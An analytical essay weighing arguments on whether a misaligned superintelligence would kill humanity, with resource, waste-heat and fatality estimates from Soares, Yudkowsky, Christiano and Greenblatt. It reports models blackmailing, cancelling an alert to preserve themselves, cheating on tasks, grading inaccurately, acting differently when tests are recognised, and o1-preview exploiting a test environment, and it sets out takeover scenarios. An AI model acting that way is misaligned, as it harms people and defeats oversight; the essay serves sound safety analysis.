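Yudkowsky and Soares believe that developers will have only one real attempt to make a powerful AI safe. In their view, up to some point an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. Past that point it would succeed if it tried, so developers need methods that keep it from ever trying, but they can test those methods only beforehand.

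Barnett and colleagues doubt that the change would be so sharp. They compare future AIs with Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. While AIs have that intermediate level of power, they argue, developers could observe problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when its models became much better at following instructions. MacAskill similarly imagines people using each generation of AI to help align the next. The book's defenders answer that slower progress would reduce the danger only slightly.

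Gradual progress would help most with flaws that become visible while people can still fix them. A drive that competes with an AI's concern for users might well be noticed in time. A drive that people satisfy for now might not be, because the AI would behave well until it had a better way to satisfy that drive.

An AI that cared about people might still leave living humans out if its concept of "people" changed. Carlsmith discusses the possibility that an AI trained not to lie might learn a new way of understanding the world in which its old concept of lying no longer applied neatly. Similarly, an AI might come to think that detailed simulations counted as people, or that frozen brains counted as survivors, and see no loss in letting everyone else die. The result for living humans could be the same as if the AI were indifferent, even if it still cared about people by its own standards.

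Carlsmith's proposal does not require an AI to share human values. He wants systems that follow instructions and refuse to take "rogue" actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such a system would judge each action itself rather than try to bring about an ideal future, much as an honest person refuses to tell a lie even if it would prevent five later ones. So even if its ideal future contained no people, it might never act to bring that future about.

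Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats in photographs. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, so they evidently do not see cats as people do, but they are reliable enough to be useful even on unfamiliar pictures. He also imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Such an AI would be dangerous only if the two differed in a situation where dishonesty led to disaster. Carlsmith thinks the book too often treats any imperfection in an AI's goals as catastrophic.

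Carlsmith's proposal would rely on other motives to restrain the AI, without changing the indifference premise. He admits that the restraint might fail. An AI pursuing a difficult long-term goal might find a route to power that its rules did not cover, or decide that the goal was worth breaking a rule for. Making the rules absolute could produce a system so cautious about breaking them that it was useless. Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange minds smarter than humans to turn down power, and hopes to do so only briefly, with AIs of intermediate ability. But he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that the restraint would work.

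Changing Lanes' *Book Review* raises the more basic question of whether a capable AI must want anything at all. A system with no wants of its own would be trivially indifferent to people, but it would have no reason to take anything from them. This becomes less reassuring as companies build agents that pursue goals for days at a time, although an agent can pursue a goal because someone asked it to, without wanting anything further.

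### What current models show

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour that they say fit their theory of "alien drives". Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in tests, and several models chose to kill a person in a staged scenario to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks. xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became excessively flattering after an update, and chatbots drove some users into delusion or suicide.

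Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human and rare. They are right that antisemitism and blackmail are familiar human vices, and hatred is different from indifference. The flattery fits the book's argument better. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, so a sign of helpfulness had diverged from helpfulness itself, as the book predicts. Barnett and colleagues regard flattery and cheating for reward as plausible sources of future risk, but see a huge gap between these and human extinction.

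*Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Anthropic published in June 2025, gave 16 models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models were willing to cancel it. Anthropic described the setup as extremely contrived, and a model that puts its own goal ahead of a life may still give that life some weight. But the results suggest that any concern these models had for the executive was sometimes too weak to stop them.

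In the same study's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. Good behaviour in a test that a model identifies as one is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure the values that models express. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Presumably nobody at OpenAI intended this, which supports the claim that training produces unplanned values. But the model valued both American and Japanese lives, which is evidence against indifference. Answers to survey questions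 may also be poor predictors of what a model would do if it had power.

Changing Lanes describes an Anthropic test that came closer to measuring behaviour. Models graded transcripts after learning that a negative judgment would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, and about 74% of their judgments were positive. In a second exercise, with no memory of the first, they learned that positive judgments would bring punishment, and the share of positive judgments fell to 3%. The models apparently changed their grades to spare someone else. This looks like concern, but it also means they graded inaccurately to pursue an aim outside the task. Concern for a transcript's author, who might be another AI, would also not necessarily extend to humanity.

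A failure to follow instructions would be just as ambiguous. Suppose a developer found in internal tests that a new model often went beyond what it was authorised to do, and decided not to release it. This would count against Carlsmith's hope that instruction-following will keep pace with capability. It would also support Barnett and colleagues' view that developers can find and correct faults as they go, at least when the faults show up in tests. But the model's behaviour would be little evidence of whether it cared if people lived.

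Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often count bad behaviour as evidence for their view without counting good behaviour against it. MacAskill, too, sees plenty of evidence that models fail to do what users want, but much less that they would try to take over. Their criticism is fair, but how much a kind act should count depends on how much more likely it is from an AI that cares about people than from one that doesn't. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is equally likely to care about people or to want only approval. If either kind of chatbot would be kind in 99% of ordinary conversations, an ordinary kind reply should not change their mind. But if the chatbot has to choose between kindness and approval, and a caring one would choose kindness 90% of the time and an approval-seeking one 30% of the time, a single kind choice makes caring three times as likely as approval-seeking.

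Barnett and colleagues call the book's theory unfalsifiable because it predicts disaster from future systems without making clear predictions about current ones. This is a good reason not to share the book's near-certainty. But it gives little reason to expect AI systems' concern for people to last, because that prediction is just as hard to test now. Current models still depend on people for electricity, hardware and tasks, so none has yet had to choose between keeping humans alive and satisfying its drives without them.

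## The argument that an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone for resources

An indifferent AI might leave people alone unless it had some reason not to, much as most deep-ocean fish are safe from people, who mostly give them no thought. The conflict premise has to supply that reason. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, assumes indifference and offers three reasons: living things contain energy, people need sunlight that the AI could use, and humans might build a second superintelligence to compete with the first. He also assumes independence and capability, since he has in mind an AI that can already build almost anything.

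### Energy from living things

Plants store sunlight as chemical energy, and wood, crops and bodies release it when they burn. An AI could use that energy to think faster or build spacecraft sooner. Soares thinks even a small gain in speed could matter to an AI with ambitions beyond the solar system. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an earlier launch would reach more of them.

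He estimated that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight over the same area, but warned that he had not done the calculation for years and was pulling the figure "straight out of a cold cache". A rough check supports him, at least on land. Living things contain around 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it on land, and burning them all would release about 2.2 × 10²² joules. That equals about nine days of average ground-level sunlight over the land, or about three days over the whole planet.

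That amount of energy would power the world for about 37 years at present rates of use, but the Sun gives off as much in 60 millionths of a second. The bodies of all living people, at roughly half a billion joules each, would power the world for two or three days. Living things might therefore be a useful fuel for an AI still building its first power plants, but they would add almost nothing to the energy supply of one that had already harnessed the Sun's output.

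One objection is that an AI could get far more resources by mining asteroids. Soares replies that it could use both Earth and the asteroids. An indifferent AI would have reason to clear a forest if doing so yields more energy than it uses, even if there are richer sources elsewhere.

This is right about an AI with machines to spare. Early on, though, a robot that is felling trees can't also be building something more useful. Suppose a robot could gather enough in a year of felling trees to build two more robots, and enough in a year on Mercury to build fifty. The AI would send its robots to Mercury first and turn to the forest only when it had no better use for them. One commenter on Soares's post made a similar point, and another answered that a capable AI would quickly build more robots. So abundant resources in space might delay the conflict for years or decades, but would not prevent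 it if the AI kept expanding.

### Enclosing the Sun

The Sun puts out about 20 trillion times as much power as the world uses, and very little of it reaches Earth. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. Soares argues that an AI could kill everyone by building one, without touching anything on Earth, because the planet would freeze. A commenter doubted that the solar system had enough accessible material, but thin collectors would not need much. Mercury alone has enough mass to supply nearly 8 kilograms per square metre of a sphere at its distance from the Sun.

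In a 2024 essay that appears on MIRI's website as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky answers people who want AI development to go faster and who say that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He starts with how much sunlight an AI would lose by leaving a gap in its collectors for Earth.

By the time sunlight has travelled the distance *d* from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of πR². Its share of the sunlight is therefore

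πR² / 4πd² = R² / (4d²).

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, given its radius of about 6,371 kilometres and its distance from the Sun of about 149.6 million kilometres. Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that does not mean he will give it to any particular person who asks.

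The AI would have to give up at least 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, which is the share that reaches Earth. To lose only that much, it would have to move each collector aside, or turn it edge-on, whenever it was about to shade the planet. If the collectors did not track Earth, they would have to leave open a ring all the way round the sphere, covering every part that Earth passes behind. With R as Earth's radius and d as its distance from the Sun, the ring is 2R wide and 2πd long, so its area is 4πRd. Dividing by the sphere's area, 4πd², gives R/d, or about 4 parts in 100,000. The same share of Arnault's fortune is about $7 million.

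Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, which a commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* noted is far from accurate. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so a swarm closer to the Sun would need a wider gap for the whole Sun to be visible from Earth. Other collectors farther out could catch the extra light that missed Earth. An AI able to surround a star could presumably also keep track of a planet, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much energy the AI would give up by sparing Earth's sunlight.

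But a gap would not be enough to keep Earth habitable. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that all the energy a Dyson sphere uses must leave it as waste heat, except for any it beams out of the system. If a swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power from it as it now receives from the Sun. Sunlight through the gap would roughly double that amount. The commenter who raised this problem thought that an AI could direct the heat elsewhere or shield Earth from it without losing much more energy, but it would have to make a deliberate effort to do so.

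The waste heat also complicates Soares's claim that Earth would freeze. If the collectors around the Sun left no gap for sunlight to reach Earth, the planet would go dark but might stay warm, because the waste heat would arrive as infrared radiation. Earth would freeze if the AI stored the energy, beamed it elsewhere or took the Sun apart. Nearly everyone would starve even if Earth stayed warm, because plants cannot use infrared radiation to grow. A few people might survive underground by growing food under lamps run on nuclear or geothermal power, if the AI left them the means.

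Critics of the comparison with Arnault point out that he has given around $100 million to charity. Another commenter said that people would only be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. Yudkowsky's point was narrower than these objections suggest. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie "if he wanted to", and his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would. Similarly, the solar system is so large that an AI would lose little by sparing Earth, but that gives it no reason to do so.

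This argument seems correct for an AI with no concern at all for people, since it would then have no reason to give up even a tiny gain in resources to spare them, but it depends heavily on that concern being exactly zero. Christiano estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and replies that even a very slight preference for human survival could outweigh that. The hope of gaining something from trade with people might also outweigh it. Another commenter noted that Earth's sunlight would be a far smaller share of the AI's resources if the AI could also reach other stars.

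### Heat and land on Earth

An AI might make Earth unlivable long before it could enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere. In his comment on Soares's post, Christiano called the climate effects of rapid industrialisation more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. Rapid industrialisation here means the fast growth of AI-run factories, power plants and computers, first on Earth and then in space. Nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat.

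The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 billion billion joules, an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 238 watts per square metre of its surface. The table starts from the 2025 energy supply and shows, by simple arithmetic, what would happen if energy use kept doubling and the extra energy came from fuels such as uranium or hydrogen.

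| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Watts per square metre | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.02% | 0.04 | Negligible |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1% | 2.4 | 0.7°C |
| 9 | 9,700 | 8% | 19 | 6°C |
| 12 | 78,000 | 64% | 153 | 38°C |
| 13 | 156,000 | 128% | 305 | 66°C |

The last column uses the rule that the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. It leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would add to the warming. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps nearly 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. At the same ratio of warming to heat, six doublings of energy use would cause nearly 2°C of warming, on top of any from greenhouse gases. Waste heat would match all the sunlight Earth absorbs between the twelfth and thirteenth doublings. The average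 surface temperature would then be about 70°C even without feedbacks, and people would have died long before then unless they had cooled shelters.

The starting figure of 19 terawatts slightly overstates the heat that people add today, because wind, water and solar power mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the planet anyway. Even an error of a factor of two would shift these results by only one doubling.

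The speed of growth makes a much larger difference. At the 2025 growth rate of 1.7%, six doublings would take about 250 years, and matching the absorbed sunlight, which takes about thirteen doublings, would take about 520. If AI-run industry doubled every year, those times would fall to six years and about 13 years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) modelled Earth-like planets where energy use grew by about 1% a year, and found that they would stop being habitable within about 1,000 years, whether the energy came from starlight or from fuels on the planet.

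An AI could avoid much of this heat by using only the sunlight that reaches the ground, but then it would need land. If its solar panels produced an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night, supplying 1,200 terawatts would take about 30 million square kilometres of panels. That is a fifth of the world's land and nearly twice the area now used for crops. If the AI's power use doubled three more times, the panels would need more land than Earth has. An AI could therefore harm even a farming family that needs nothing from it, because its panels might cover their fields.

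Whether this happens depends on how much the AI builds on Earth before it moves its industry into space. It would have its own reasons to move, because heat makes computers harder to cool and in space it could keep adding surfaces to radiate heat away. The waste heat would add only about 0.6 watts per square metre if the AI moved after four doublings, but about 38 if it moved after ten, enough to make much of the planet deadly. Machines can work at temperatures that would kill people, so an indifferent AI would have no reason to stop at a level that people could survive. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by something more like a month than a year, but an indifferent AI would gain nothing by accepting even that delay.

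Waste heat and land use are more convincing dangers than burning the biosphere for fuel, because ordinary growth would kill people as a side effect, without anyone deciding that their bodies or forests were worth collecting. The danger is much smaller if growth on Earth runs into limits, such as shortages of materials or sites for power plants, after a few doublings.

### Preventing a rival superintelligence

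Soares's third reason is that humans who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could compete with the first for resources or threaten it. This reason applies even if the AI wants nothing that people use. He thinks killing people would probably be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt, because clever people would keep looking for ways around the monitoring. It would also be easier than building everything to withstand whatever they might create.

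One commenter replied that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using little more energy than it takes to keep the person alive. Yudkowsky says that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's bodies going. If each guard also ran on 100 watts, three guards per person would bring the total to about 3.2 terawatts. That is roughly a sixth of the world's present energy use, which would be a serious burden for a young AI. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would need only about one part in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

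An indifferent AI would choose between guarding people and killing them by comparing the resources each would take. If killing everyone took fewer, the AI would do it, even if guarding them took only a small share of its resources.

A better objection is that the AI could disarm humanity without killing everyone, for example by seizing advanced computer chips and the factories that make them. Another commenter suggested that it could wreck human infrastructure instead, because eight billion people living like cavemen could not build a superintelligence any time soon. The same commenter admitted that this might be just as bad for most people, who depend on global supply chains to stay alive. But the survivors would be farmers and foragers with no means of building a rival, and hunting them down would take effort while making the AI almost no safer. Fear of a rival therefore gives an AI much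 more reason to destroy industrial civilisation than to kill everyone.

The motive would also be strongest when the AI was least able to act on it. A new competitor would be most dangerous to a superintelligence that was only slightly ahead, but at that stage the AI might still need people to run its power plants and make its chips, and killing them would shut it down. Once it could do without people, its lead might be so large that nothing they built would threaten it.

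Some commenters thought that a superintelligence would face a greater threat from new AIs it built than from anything humans built, though it could face both. People might still be in danger while the AI no longer needed them but still considered what they might build a threat. The length of that period would depend on how quickly the AI gained power after becoming independent.

### Whether an AI would keep expanding

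The sunlight and waste-heat arguments both assume that the AI would keep seeking more energy. A superintelligence satisfied with a few gigawatts would have no use for a Dyson sphere and would barely warm the planet. Yudkowsky acknowledges this assumption and defends it partly by pointing to what developers want. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered no one, the company would consider it a failure and build another. AI companies hope to cure cancer and ageing, and an AI that gave up easily would be little help with that.

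Yudkowsky's essay gives OpenAI's o1-preview model as an early example of this persistence. In a test of hacking skills, the model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found an unprotected control system and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky explains that training had rewarded the model for reaching correct answers, which taught it to notice errors and try other approaches. He expects training on harder problems to produce more of this behaviour.

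This is good evidence that training can make a model persistent, but the task had a clear end, and getting the text took very little energy. As with the later break-in at Hugging Face, persistence on one task is little evidence that a model would keep expanding after finishing it.

Yudkowsky also gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn. He says it would be more complicated to build a version that won just as well but let its opponent have a pawn or two. Commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* responded with examples of programs for other board games. The professional Go player Michael Redmond has analysed games that the program AlphaGo played against itself and, according to one commenter, often found the winning side wasting points near the end. A side leading by 2.5 points might win by only 0.5, because AlphaGo's developers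 had trained it to win, not to maximise its margin. Go programs that do maximise their margin reportedly play much more aggressively.

A system can be far better than any human at a task and still have no use for extra resources once success is assured. AlphaGo gave up points because its goal was only to win, and it did not need them. An AI with a similarly limited goal would not protect Earth's sunlight, but if taking it required any effort, the AI would have a small reason not to bother, so the indifference that makes an expanding AI dangerous would work in people's favour.

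Yudkowsky has two further replies. The first is that an AI with modest aims might build a less modest one to serve it, just as a very lazy person might create tireless servants. This is possible, but an AI whose goal included keeping its effect on the world small would have a reason not to do so. His second reply is that the argument doesn't require every superintelligence to expand. Many people are content with what they have, but humanity as a whole has spread over most of the planet. If companies keep building superintelligences, a single expansionist one is enough to use up the sunlight.

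That last reply assumes that the others would not stop it. An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts would still lose them if a rival enclosed the Sun, so it would have Soares's reason for preventing rivals from emerging. It might need to control the world's chip factories and watch any human or AI able to build another AI. Humans could then survive for as long as it stayed in charge, because it would have no use for their land or sunlight, but they would have no say in how it ran the world.

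## Whether slight concern for humans would be enough to spare them

Even an AI that never stopped expanding would give up very little by leaving people alive. In his 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano estimated that killing them would gain it only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, even a tiny preference for people being alive or dead would decide whether the AI killed them. His reply mainly tests the indifference premise, because the argument for extinction would then require the AI to have no concern for humans at all, not just very little. It also tests the no-bargain premise, since someone other than humans might offer the AI something in exchange for sparing them.

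### What sparing people would cost

For an AI, the main drawback of keeping people alive is delay. It might have to build more slowly on Earth or stop to put people in shelters, and meanwhile the expansion of the universe would carry galaxies out of its reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that a signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is three times 1/16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the loss at "about one part in five billion" and argues that so small a loss gives humanity little reason to rush.

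At this rate, a month's delay loses one part in 66 billion and a day's delay loses one part in two trillion. Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth corresponds to delays from five and a half years down to two days. The delay he expected, roughly a month, falls well within that range. These figures assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, which is the standard view among cosmologists, but Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on it.

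Whatever the AI let people keep afterwards, it would lose far less than it lost through the delay. The reachable region contains at least 10²¹ stars, so leaving humanity the whole Sun would mean giving up at most one part in 10²¹ of them. The sunlight that reaches Earth, which Yudkowsky compared to $77 of a billionaire's fortune, is less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend much more than that on protecting the environment and avoiding harm to animals they mostly don't care about. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, and he thought they would give more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. He could imagine someone putting the chance that an AI would care slightly about people as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

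Yudkowsky answered, in Christiano's summary, that human kindness came from a series of accidents that an AI would not share, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours. Christiano replied that a long list of such accidents makes it seem that kindness can easily arise in many ways. His reply is reasonable, but these accidents all happened to one species, so they are weak evidence about minds that developed in a completely different way.

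Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but considered three causes more likely than pure indifference. The first was war between AIs. If sparing humans delayed an AI by a few days, the total resources available would barely change, but in a war the AI's side could lose most of its share. The second was that a fairly weak AI might kill people during a takeover, either to carry out threats or because it had no other reliable way to stop them from resisting. The third was that an AI might have some other preference that conflicted with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a data centre, or disliking people.

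Slight concern would do little to prevent deaths from these causes. If killing most people raised an AI's chance of a successful takeover by one percentage point, its expected gain would be a hundredth of everything it hoped to control. That is ten million times the billionth it might give up out of slight concern for humans.

Soares replied that his post had been about an AI with no concern for people at all, and added a note saying so. He also expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage, so wars between AIs would be short. His reply is a fair defence of the post, but it leaves open how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent to people.

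### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to combine these considerations into a single estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He warns that the notes are "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. All his figures assume that an AI takeover happens. He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. He also counts it as death if an AI copies someone's mind into a computer without consent, unless the person would accept this after thinking it over.

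He starts with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if AIs with full power had no reason to prevent it. He gives an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either their own concern or compensation from someone else. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that the AIs prevent these deaths, which he rounds to 70%. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. Allowing for this cuts the 20% to 15% and raises the product to 72%. The chance that the AIs would not want to expand quickly adds a little more.

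That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance of extinction, equal to the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone. Greenblatt expects industrial expansion to kill about 30% of people on average. Half of that comes from extinction, and the rest about equally from cases where a large fraction die and cases where a smaller fraction do.

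He adds two smaller risks. AIs might actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, perhaps because training had left them with odd preferences about humans. He gives this a 4% chance of causing extinction and an 8% chance of causing many deaths. The takeover itself might also kill people. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

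The three extinction risks, 15%, 4% and 5%, add up to 24%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) = 22%.

Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. He then estimates that about 35% of people die in the cases without extinction, which roughly matches his earlier figures. In those cases, expansion kills about 16% of people, the takeover about 21% and active motives perhaps 3%, so about 64% survive all three. Total expected deaths are therefore 25% plus 35% of the remaining 75%, or about 51% of people.

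This expected share differs from Christiano's 50%, which was the chance that billions of people would die. A 50% expected death toll could mean that half of humanity is certain to die, or that there is a 50% chance everyone dies. Greenblatt's estimate lies between these extremes.

His estimate depends most on the 85%. One reader of the essay could not put the chance of even slight concern above 10–15%. The reader gave about 1% to preferences from training, reasoning that developers who could instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. They gave another 1% to deals with humans in other worlds and 5–10% to trade with aliens. The table shows how much this disagreement changes the estimate, assuming that every AI without a motive to spare people causes extinction as it expands.

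| | Greenblatt | With the reader's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Some motive to keep people alive | 85% | 10–15% |
| Extinction from industrial expansion | 15% | 85–90% |
| Extinction from active motives | 4% | 4% |
| Extinction from the takeover itself | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction from any of these | About 25% | 86–91% |
| Expected share of people who die | About 50% | 91–94% |

The reader and Greenblatt agree about most of the reasoning, but their estimates of the chance of extinction differ by more than 60 percentage points. The premise they disagree about is a probability that no experiment has measured.

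### Whether an AI would kill half of humanity

In 2026 the researcher John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He compared this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He thought that very few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity, just as very few combinations of speed and angle in a crash would kill about half the passengers.

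Levin also expected that people would resist desperately if an AI's factories were about to boil the oceans, and that either they would stop the AI or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down, and deaths could rise very quickly once they failed. He also doubted that a rogue AI would decide what to do by counting the galaxies it stood to lose. Current models often misbehave by lapsing into delusional or malicious personas, so he thought a future one might kill people even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

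Levin gave a 29% chance that humanity would either die out or be reduced to a tiny remnant kept by an AI in zoo-like conditions. He gave an 8% chance that a superintelligence would kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. These figures are not conditional on a takeover, so they are not directly comparable with Greenblatt's. Levin's only estimate that is conditional on a takeover is an expected death toll of about 89% of people.

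The 89% follows from the other figures if takeovers account for the first two outcomes, 37% in all, and the middle outcome kills half of humanity on average. Expected deaths are then 33% of humanity (29% plus 4%), and 33 divided by 37 is 89%. But this calculation counts none of the outcomes with few deaths as takeovers. If a tenth of them were takeovers in which the AI spared nearly everyone, the figure would fall to about 76%. Slight concern might produce such takeovers, so the 89% depends partly on assuming an answer to the question in dispute.

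The comparison with airliners is also not very convincing. Everyone on an aircraft goes through the same crash, but people live in different places and depend on different supplies. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, which is the kind of intermediate result that Levin considers unlikely. His point about resistance is stronger for the period before an AI has secured control. After that, people might object to its factories without threatening it enough to make killing them worthwhile.

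Greenblatt thinks even the takeover might kill relatively few people, because coups often kill few. A critic objected that coup leaders need people to rule, whereas an AI would not. Greenblatt answered that rulers of mineral-rich countries need very few of their citizens, and that avoiding bloodshed is still often the best way to seize power. But such rulers need at least soldiers and officials, so the comparison is weaker for an AI whose robots could do those jobs.

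### Caring about something other than living people

Soares accepts that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but he doubts it would want the people alive today. If $5 would satisfy the preferences of every fish, he might pay it, but he would rather spend the money helping the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI with a slight fondness for people might similarly prefer to replace them with something it liked better.

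Even an AI that wanted to give people what they wanted would have to decide what that meant. It might grant wishes that only the most careful people could use without destroying themselves. Soares asked what it would do for a baby, and whether it would let the baby grow up. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought an AI might abandon the idea of kindness to existing creatures after further reflection. Similarly, people who stop believing in gods stop trying to please them, without feeling that they have become less kind.

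Christiano replied that anyone trying to help a weaker creature would normally notice if it hated the proposed help, and would try something else. He added that people would tell the AI very clearly that they did not want to die. This seems a good answer for an AI that cares about what people say they want, but not for one that merely likes having human-shaped things around. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

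The ways of preserving people that take the fewest resources are also the ones that the fewest people would count as survival. Greenblatt thinks that avoiding catastrophic damage to Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while it ruined the rest of the planet would take less, and keeping only computer copies of their minds might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared enough to devote ten trillionths of its resources to people might therefore keep copies and let everyone's bodies die. Greenblatt replied in later discussion that scanning people would also take time, because the AI would have to gather them before they died. He thought shelters would add only a small delay, and that an AI with any respect for people's wishes would probably accept it.

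Soares and Greenblatt agree that people who survived in the shelters would be permanently disempowered. Soares described the best outcome of a takeover as something like life as zoo animals, and Greenblatt also expects humans to lose control of the future.

### A preference too weak to pay for a galaxy

Slight concern could also fail to save humans because the reachable universe is so large. One critic of Greenblatt's essay gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but still let everyone die to gain one more galaxy.

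An AI that delays for a month loses about 15 billion of the 10²¹ stars within reach. The reader who gave the lower figure for slight concern imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. For this AI, letting all 8.3 billion people die would be as bad as losing 8.3 million stars, which it would lose in about 24 minutes of delay. The reader meant the example to show how slight concern could save humanity, but this AI would let everyone die if saving them took a month.

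Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of concern, one that would lead an AI to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to spare people even after learning how many galaxies that share contained. He thinks people often have this kind of concern, and that even fairly committed utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they produce, would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not have this kind of concern.

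Unless someone offers AIs something in exchange for sparing people, his 85% therefore depends on AIs restraining what they do to people who already exist. This restraint is closer to Carlsmith's idea of an AI that refuses certain actions than to a weak preference for human company.

### Impatience and competition

The estimates so far assume an AI that values a galaxy colonised a billion years from now as much as one colonised today. Many people would not be that patient, and an AI might not be either. If it valued everything 0.1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 83 parts in a million of that value. That is more than five million times the loss from galaxies alone, so a willingness to give up a billionth of its resources for humans would be far too little to make it accept the delay.

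Greenblatt replies that impatience would also make a takeover less likely. Much of the benefit might come too late to matter to an impatient AI, so it would have more reason to make a deal with humans instead. That effect matters if the AI is very impatient. But an AI that discounts the future by 0.1% a year would value the gains from a takeover only about 1% less if the takeover took ten years. It would have almost as much reason to seize power as a patient AI, and much less reason to spare anyone.

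Competition could make sparing humans a larger sacrifice, even for patient AIs. Suppose two AIs control equal amounts of industry, and each doubles its industry every month. If one stops for a month to build shelters for humans, the other becomes twice as large. If they then divide the reachable universe in proportion to their size, the AI that stopped gets a third instead of half. If both had stopped for the same month, each would have kept its half share and lost one part in 66 billion of what it would otherwise have gotten.

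The outcome therefore depends on whether the AIs can make and enforce an agreement. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that they could do so before their industry boiled the oceans. He also argues that competition would not necessarily eliminate AIs that care about people, because such an AI could pursue power as hard as its rivals and act on its concern once its position was secure. But that would save people only if they were still alive then.

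An AI might also care slightly about humans and never act on it. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations are very bad at acting on minor priorities that need few resources but differ from whatever else they are doing. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion would be better able to do this, since it would already be planning its use of Earth in detail.

### Payment from aliens or other worlds

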